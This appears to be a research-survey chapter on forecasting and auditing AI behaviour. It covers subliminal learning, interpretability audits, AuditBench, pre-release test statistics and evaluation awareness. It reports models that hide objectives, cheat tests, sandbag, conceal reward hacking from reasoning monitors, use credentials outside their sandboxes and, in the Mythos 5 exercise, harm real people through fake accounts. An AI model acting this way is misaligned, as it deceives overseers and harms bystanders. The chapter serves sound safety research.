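Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the hardest side effect to forecast by reading the training data, because one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction. When someone asks the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

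Cloud and colleagues showed that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, explain how numbers can carry an instruction. For any possible instruction s, let

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is the start of a sequence, y is the teacher's continuation, and p is the probability that the original model would give that continuation if it had the instruction s. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, L is lowest for the instruction that the teacher actually had. In principle, then, the numbers identify the instruction.

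Suppose the instruction to love cats raises the chance that the model's next number is even from 50% to 52%. Nobody who reads a few rows will notice. But 10,000 numbers would include about 5,200 even ones instead of 5,000, an excess that would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tries. Someone who counted them would find the surplus, but to connect it with cats, they would have to know how this particular model's numbers change when it is told to love cats.

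The student's weights contain that information because the student started as a copy of the teacher. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's numbers, and one way to raise it is to reproduce the instruction's internal effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence for this account from Blank and colleagues, who found that the student learns an internal change that closely matches the effect of the teacher's instruction.

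Hu and colleagues tried two ways to recover the instruction from the numbers. They first had GPT-5.4-mini look at examples and propose instructions over many rounds, with a score for each proposal. It never named the right animal in 20 runs. They then used the model that had produced the data, adjusting a set of artificial tokens until it predicted the numbers well. They asked the model to put those tokens into words and kept the wording that best fitted the data. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A forecast is therefore possible even here, but in this experiment it required access to the weights of the model that produced the data, which an outside auditor who receives only the dataset would not have.

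Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on context. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with its training system prompt, but in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

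Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced subliminal learning without LoRA in a small Pythia model. They also passed preferences between models with different starting weights, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that teacher and student must start from the same weights. The effect was usually much weaker across models. Among students that showed a stronger preference than any control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

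Part of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher, and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training signal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model with different random seeds, so a reviewer could not rely on a fixed list of suspicious numbers.

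Developers often train new models on answers that older models wrote, so traits more harmful than a fondness for cats could be passed on. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini trained only on example answers. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering the training data worked surprisingly badly. For a small set of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both faults, but deleting those prompts did not. Perhaps the remaining answers still carried the faults, while the replacement answers taught the model something better. Engels and Nanda list subliminal learning as one of seven possible explanations, and have not found which examples were responsible.

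*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning, such as inoculation prompting, require developers to know which trait the data carries. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found in experiments with favourite colours that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Since inspecting the examples reveals little, a designer could instead set requirements for their source, such as a record of which model wrote each answer, what instructions it had and how it behaves in tests.

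### How common such data is

Ye and colleagues' collection shows that natural-looking data can have unexpected effects, and that a search can find thousands of examples. It does not show how often a developer would come across such data by accident, because the search set out to find effects that readers would not predict. The evolutionary search went through about 190,000 datasets to contribute 2,235 to the collection, but that ratio is not a reliable estimate either, because the search got better at producing such datasets as it ran and could keep only one for each description.

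Chen and colleagues' benchmark is biased in the opposite direction. Most of its harmful datasets contain examples of the fault they are meant to teach, so a careful reader has something to find. Their forecaster relies on a language model's judgment of how corrupt a dataset looks, and would probably do worse on datasets that a search had selected because they look innocent to a language model. Its AUROC of 0.801 is therefore likely to be too optimistic for data with well-hidden effects, while the researchers' 63% is likely to be too pessimistic for data in general. Neither study estimates how many ordinary datasets have a serious side effect, which is what a developer would most like to know.

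The two studies help apply van de Poel's distinction between carelessness and ignorance. If a forecaster gives a 71% chance that training on a dataset will lead to deception, a company that trains on it and does not test the finished model for deception has been careless. But a company could fairly claim ignorance of the effects of training on the taco recipes, at least if it had tried to find out.

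### Trying the data on another model

When developers can't predict a dataset's side effects by reading it, they can fine-tune a cheaper model on it and see what changes. Chen and colleagues found that three leading models forecast side effects much better when they could see how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 82% also worked on a model eight times as large.

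Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared forecasting by reading with forecasting by experiment more directly. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated with a model's results at about 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Results from the other two models correlated with that model's results at 0.71. A simpler experiment, in which they instructed a model to show a trait instead of training it to and measured what else changed, reached 0.58.

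Some of the side effects came from traits that a designer might well ask for. Training models to be cooperative, for example, made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. A team that had listed both cooperation and safety among its values could have discovered this conflict by training a small model before spending money on a large one.

A trial run reveals only the behaviours that someone thinks to measure, and its results may not apply to a different kind of training. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of training on example answers. A dataset's effect can also depend on what the model has already learned. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that if a model has read documents that give one character two behaviours, later fine-tuning on the first can bring out the second. A trial on a model that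 had never read those documents would not reveal this effect. Trials are also less reliable for datasets whose effects are hardest to predict by reading them. In Ye and colleagues' study, only 53% of the datasets whose effect all three guessing models had missed affected all five of the other models, compared with 84% of those whose effect they had predicted.

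## Reading a model's internals to predict and audit behaviour

Fine-tuning a small model on a dataset reveals only the side effects that someone measures, and reading the dataset often reveals fewer. Developers can also examine the numbers inside the model. In the two-weight spam filter, those numbers fully explain the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers are far from explaining a large network that completely, but they can now predict some effects of training and find some faults that other researchers have deliberately hidden.

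### From activations to features

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. One number in a model's activations often contributes to several unrelated features, which makes single numbers hard to interpret, though they are the obvious place to start.

Suppose, for example, that each list of activations has only two numbers, and the model uses three directions for three features: (1, 0) for flattery, (−0.5, 0.87) for physics and (−0.5, −0.87) for France. The first number is part of all three directions, so its value alone doesn't reveal which feature is active. But if only one feature is active at a time, someone who knows the directions can tell that the activation (−1, 1.74) means physics at strength 2.

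A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. It approximates each list h as

h ≈ b + a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of one feature. Its training favours close approximations in which nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then look at the passages that make a feature active and give it a label. OpenAI's researchers used this kind of tool to find the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment.

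The labels are hypotheses, and a list of features does not by itself explain how the network works. Turner and colleagues point out that even with perfect features, a network's weights can appear to connect two features that never interact in practice.

### Scoring data against a trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to use directions before training. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers instruct a model to be sycophantic or the opposite, and subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. The difference is a direction that represents the trait.

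They can then score a dataset without training on it. They run each training answer through the model, do the same with the answer the model would have given by itself, and compute

score = average of (h<sub>training</sub> − h<sub>own</sub>) · v

where v is the persona vector at length 1. The dot product, or projection, measures how far a list of activations extends in the direction of the trait. If v is (0.6, 0.8), a training answer at (3, 4) has a projection of 5, and if the model's own answer is at (3, 1.5), its projection is 3. The example scores 2, so training on it should make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a model that would have flattered the user anyway has little flattery to learn from the example.

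As with a trial run on a small model, the developer first needs a list of traits to look for.

### Predicting what preference training will amplify

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to remove the need for a list. They work at Goodfire, which is building these methods into a product called Silico, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They studied preference training, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one and the model learns to favour answers like the first. Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 such pairs.

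They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the pairs by subject. For each combination of a feature group and a subject, they computed

Δ = (average of u within the subject) − (average of u elsewhere)

where u is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers are often longer, which makes many features look popular.

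Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pairs concern dangerous requests presented as fiction. A refusal feature appears in 300 of the preferred answers and 700 of the rejected ones, so u averages −0.4. If u averages +0.02 over the other pairs, Δ is −0.42, and the developer should expect training to make the model refuse such requests less often.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the training and compared the predicted changes in features with the actual ones. For broad changes, R² was 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the results. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, it was 0.58. They attribute the gap partly to the small size of the groups, many of which contained about 260 pairs each, or 0.1% of the data. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the research, gives only the higher figure.

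Both figures should be read with some caution. The prompts for the comparison came from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of request. The researchers also measured success by feature activity, which can increase without any change that a user would notice. Broad changes are easier to find in other ways. For example, a simple count will show whether preferred answers contain more tables. The predictions were weaker for context-specific changes, which are harder to guess.

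The individual faults are more persuasive than the averages. In many of Dolci's pairs, the preferred answer complies with a dangerous request and the rejected one refuses. In one, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer. Preference training made all four models tested (7 to 70 billion parameters) more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the effect was a general drop in refusals.

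An overall score can miss specific changes in behaviour, such as increased sycophancy. Ordinary tests showed little change after training, but the model had become more flattering towards people who sent it pseudo-profound nonsense about physics. It also gave more links when users asked about sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. The oddest group of examples led it to write fan fiction in which characters bathing in a pond pass wind and kill the nearby fish. Goodfire asks how anyone would think to write a test for that. A developer could find this behaviour by looking through the groups of examples before training, without having to anticipate it.

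Goodfire argues that this is better than having a language model read the dataset, because that model must guess what another model will learn. The R² figures don't test that claim, since they compare the predictions with the results of training, not with the language model's predictions.

### Changing what the model learns

A developer who knows what the data will teach can try to keep the good and remove the bad. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. The ideal outcome of training is a model in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

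π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before training, r is the reward, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering answer are equally likely at first, the frank one earns 1, the flattering one earns 1.5, and β is 0.5. After training, the flattering answer has a probability of 73%.

In reward shaping, a detector reads the model's activations and gives each answer a score s for the unwanted trait. Training then replaces the reward r with r − λs, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the frank one, λ = 0.5 keeps the two equally likely, and λ = 1 cuts the flattering answer's probability to 27%. A developer can therefore set λ high enough to more than offset the data's tendency to reinforce the trait.

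Reward shaping restored the models' refusals of harmful requests more consistently than the other methods, and kept much of the improvement in general ability. Inoculation prompting, which had prevented reward hacking from spreading in other experiments, did not consistently help here. The researchers also tested the methods on a fault they had planted by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins. This made the model mention goblins in about half its answers, which the researchers then largely prevented during training. A text search for "goblin" would also have found the rewritten examples, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the repair works than that the researchers' search does.

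The researchers only partly repaired the context-specific faults. Of the four they tried to correct, including the flattery about physics, only the rate of invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Deleting the examples of unpleasant fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it after preference training. An earlier stage of training contained many more such stories, and the researchers suspect that related examples had strengthened what the model already knew.

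Correcting one behaviour can also change others. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only bold text, the model often used fewer emojis, tables and dashes as well, because some of their detectors for bold text responded to formatting in general. This hardly matters for formatting, but if a detector for flattery also responded to kindness, using it to reduce flattery would make the model colder. A designer would need to test for that separately.

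### A hidden objective

Other researchers use the same tools on finished models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective, a form of reward hacking, which the model also learned not to admit to. They asked teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them what to look for. Jermyn, in a summary of the work, calls such an investigation an alignment audit.

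Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the teams succeeded because they read the model's internals. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and a keyword search can reveal the objective if the data describes it. Four teams are also too few for a fair comparison, and no team can repeat the exercise, because its members then know the answer.

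### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to repeat the game thousands of times. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

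The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training them on invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

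| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words are already chosen | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

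The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The investigator used one of them to expose a model that gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. The tool had the model write the user's messages, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

Tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

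Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For the model that cheats on tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty misled the investigator, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. The investigator they used, Haiku 4.5, was small compared with other models available at the time.

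Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *AuditBench* warns that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, whereas a trait like GPT-4o's flattery came from several changes to a long training process. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), one planted behaviour became consistently harder to read when researchers generated the training data differently, and the ranking of training methods also changed. A tool's score on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how the behaviours were planted.

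### Putting activations into words

Sparse autoencoders leave people with long lists of features to interpret. Newer tools produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *AuditBench* it was one of the two most useful tools that read internals. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. On an easy version of that model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle. (Two of the tools that work from outside the model reached 15.)

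Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, V, turns a list of activations h into a description, and the second, R, tries to recover the list from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the recovered ones. A vague description gives R little to work with, so V learns to include more of what the activations contain. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions or decide in advance what to look for.

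Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for problems, and found cases in which the model took a conversation to be a test but did not write this anywhere. They confirmed the main findings by other means. Such confirmation is essential because the training rewards descriptions for helping R, whether or not they are true. A fluent description that is only partly right can still reduce the error, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which parts are true.

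Simpler tools may be enough for some audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing single neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals. They tested this on models with emergent misalignment and on models that had acquired traits through subliminal learning, where reading the training data is of little use. However, single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

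### A penalty that taught silence

Much of what developers know about a model's intentions comes from the reasoning many models write out before they answer, which is more accessible than their internals. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally weakened that link. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking also took the model's written reasoning into account. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's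 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

To see how training could have this effect, suppose a successful hack gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt at a problem too hard for the model gets 0, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions the hack is 0.4. Hacking openly then gets 0.6 and hacking silently gets 1, so training favours hacking silently over hacking openly or trying honestly. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the change.

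The 61% makes the change in behaviour look better than it was. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

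Google gives the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also shows that a network's opacity can depend on its training as well as its design. The design stayed the same throughout the run, but Google's training made the network's behaviour harder to follow.

Internal detectors could fail in the same way if developers train against them. Bhalla and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they strengthened a refusal direction in the model's activations during training. Afterwards, adding the same direction had less effect. They think a model trained on data that opposes such an intervention can learn to bypass it. Reward shaping, which puts a detector's score directly into the reward, worked well in their experiments, but a team that relies on it would be wise to reserve a separate detector for checking only.

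### Narrower aims for research

The largest interpretability teams have lowered their expectations of fully explaining a model. Google DeepMind's team changed course first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the move with an example from Anthropic, where adding a simple direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods for dealing with the model's awareness that it is being tested.

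Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, and now puts more weight on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

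Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network made sense. He finds at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. He thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

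If Cammarata is right, Wood and Rebera were too quick to call large models opaque in principle. But he presents his view as a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, which OpenAI has considered buying or partnering with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if researchers understood most neurons individually, they would still have the harder job of working out what millions of them do together in a situation nobody has tried.

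### Whether behaviour is evidence enough

A sceptic could reply that designers do not need explanations, because fairness and honesty are matters of what a system does to people. Regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, even when nobody knows exactly how the medicine works, and a developer could treat a model the same way. *AuditBench* supports this view, since the best tools in it worked from behaviour alone. Interpretability researchers also rely on behaviour, since they generally confirm what a feature means by changing it and watching what the model does.

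A model's behaviour is informative only about the conditions in which it is observed, and a model, unlike a drug in a trial, can respond to being observed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025, in which researchers had trained models to underperform on purpose. Investigators without access to the internals could not reliably identify these models, because their behaviour in tests was misleading.

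Lindsey adds that evidence from outside the model is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also need to find the causes of a model's behaviour. After models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, Anthropic's researchers had to work out why, and they could not do so from a record of the behaviour alone.

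These findings are a good reason to use internal evidence where tests are least trustworthy, such as for deception. They give less support for trusting an internal reading that no behaviour confirms, because the tools in *AuditBench* often misled the investigator. Even a perfect reading of a model would not always predict its results, which also depend on the cases it is given. Amsterdam's staff, for example, could read every part of Smart Check but were still surprised by the pilot's results.

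## What testing before release can show

Nobody can yet determine how a large model will behave by examining its internals, so developers decide whether to release a model mainly by testing it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are a useful case because the company and outside testers published a good deal about how they behaved. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

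### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests for a fault and never sees it. If the fault occurs at a rate of p, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open,

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. To get the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests, as many as three days of real traffic. Three thousand flattering answers a day may be tolerable, but one set of usable instructions for a weapon may not be.

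The tests must also be independent. *Section 4a*, a reader's summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions but covered only about 1,150 scenarios. In each session, an automated investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour. If a fault never appeared and the sessions were independent, the rule would put its rate below 0.13% of such sessions. If both sessions in a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only about 1,150 independent tests, and the limit would double to 0.26%.

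### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test that records only success or failure does not show how likely each result was. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have been very unlikely to comply, or it may have come close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They either sample many answers or calculate the probability the model gives to a particular harmful text.

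They then convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which is higher for riskier prompts. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, the theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to a larger number of prompts, n. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor.

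Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10<sup>−8</sup> probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> probability. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, for 10,000 prompts and 10% for 100,000. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, and would have no warning that somebody would eventually find a prompt that causes one 10% of the time.

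Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, though mostly where the probabilities were too small to matter. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

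Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average.

They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how strongly the worst prompts would push a model towards seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad option the more likely one. The tests used two-option questions, and a model may act differently when it has to decide for itself what to do.

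A large service can be risky even if no single prompt is. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

so 500,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing will produce a failure with a probability of over 99%.

The method gets much more information from a small test than counting failures does. However, the researchers checked its forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many requests as tests, while a developer going from 10,000 tests to a month of traffic at 10 million requests a day needs a forecast for 30,000 times as many. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, which makes it sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test.

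### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three and the forecasting method both assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study cases where the sources differ, and point out that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model mishandles 5% of those. At 10 million requests a day, it fails 5,000 times a day, and passing a million more tests of the familiar kinds would not reveal these failures. Similarly, Amsterdam's welfare model passed on an earlier set of applications, then failed its pilot.

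Mythos 5 shows how much a model's behaviour in a new setting can differ from the assessment made before release. Its June 2026 system card described its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. In the same summary, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that it internally recognised these actions as transgressions.

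In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

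Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI gave the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that block cyberattacks to measure its full ability. AISI stresses that the public cannot get the model in this form. Test conditions can therefore be harsher than ordinary use as well as milder.

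Still, the incident led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The system card for Mythos 5.1 cites greater uncertainty after the disclosures as the reason. Earlier tests had found the same kind of fault, reckless action, but had not shown how far the model would take it.

### Models that suspect a test

A test also differs from real use if the model can tell the two apart. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In an early example, *AISI's work on Opus 4.8*, researchers asked the model to distinguish tests from records of real use. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

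Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and a careful model might consider it and still behave as it otherwise would have.

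Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

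Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

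If suspicion prevents misconduct in a share s of the scenarios, and the model breaks out at a rate r in the rest, the measured rate is (1 − s)r. Since the measured rate was 3.1%, r = 3.1%/(1 − s), which rises as s grows.

| Share of scenarios in which suspicion prevents misconduct | Rate in the remaining scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If awareness of being tested mattered in only 43% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would still be far better behaved than Mythos 5. To explain all of the improvement, awareness would have to prevent misconduct in about 92% of scenarios, even if Mythos 5 had suspected nothing. This is mathematically possible, since the figure in AISI's test was 96%. However, both awareness figures come from other tests, and considering the possibility of a test is unlikely to prevent misconduct every time. Most of the improvement is probably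 real, but the exact share is unknown.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. A model that attacks because it thinks nobody is real might do less harm in ordinary work than its test results suggest. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for the attacks. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks it is being tested.

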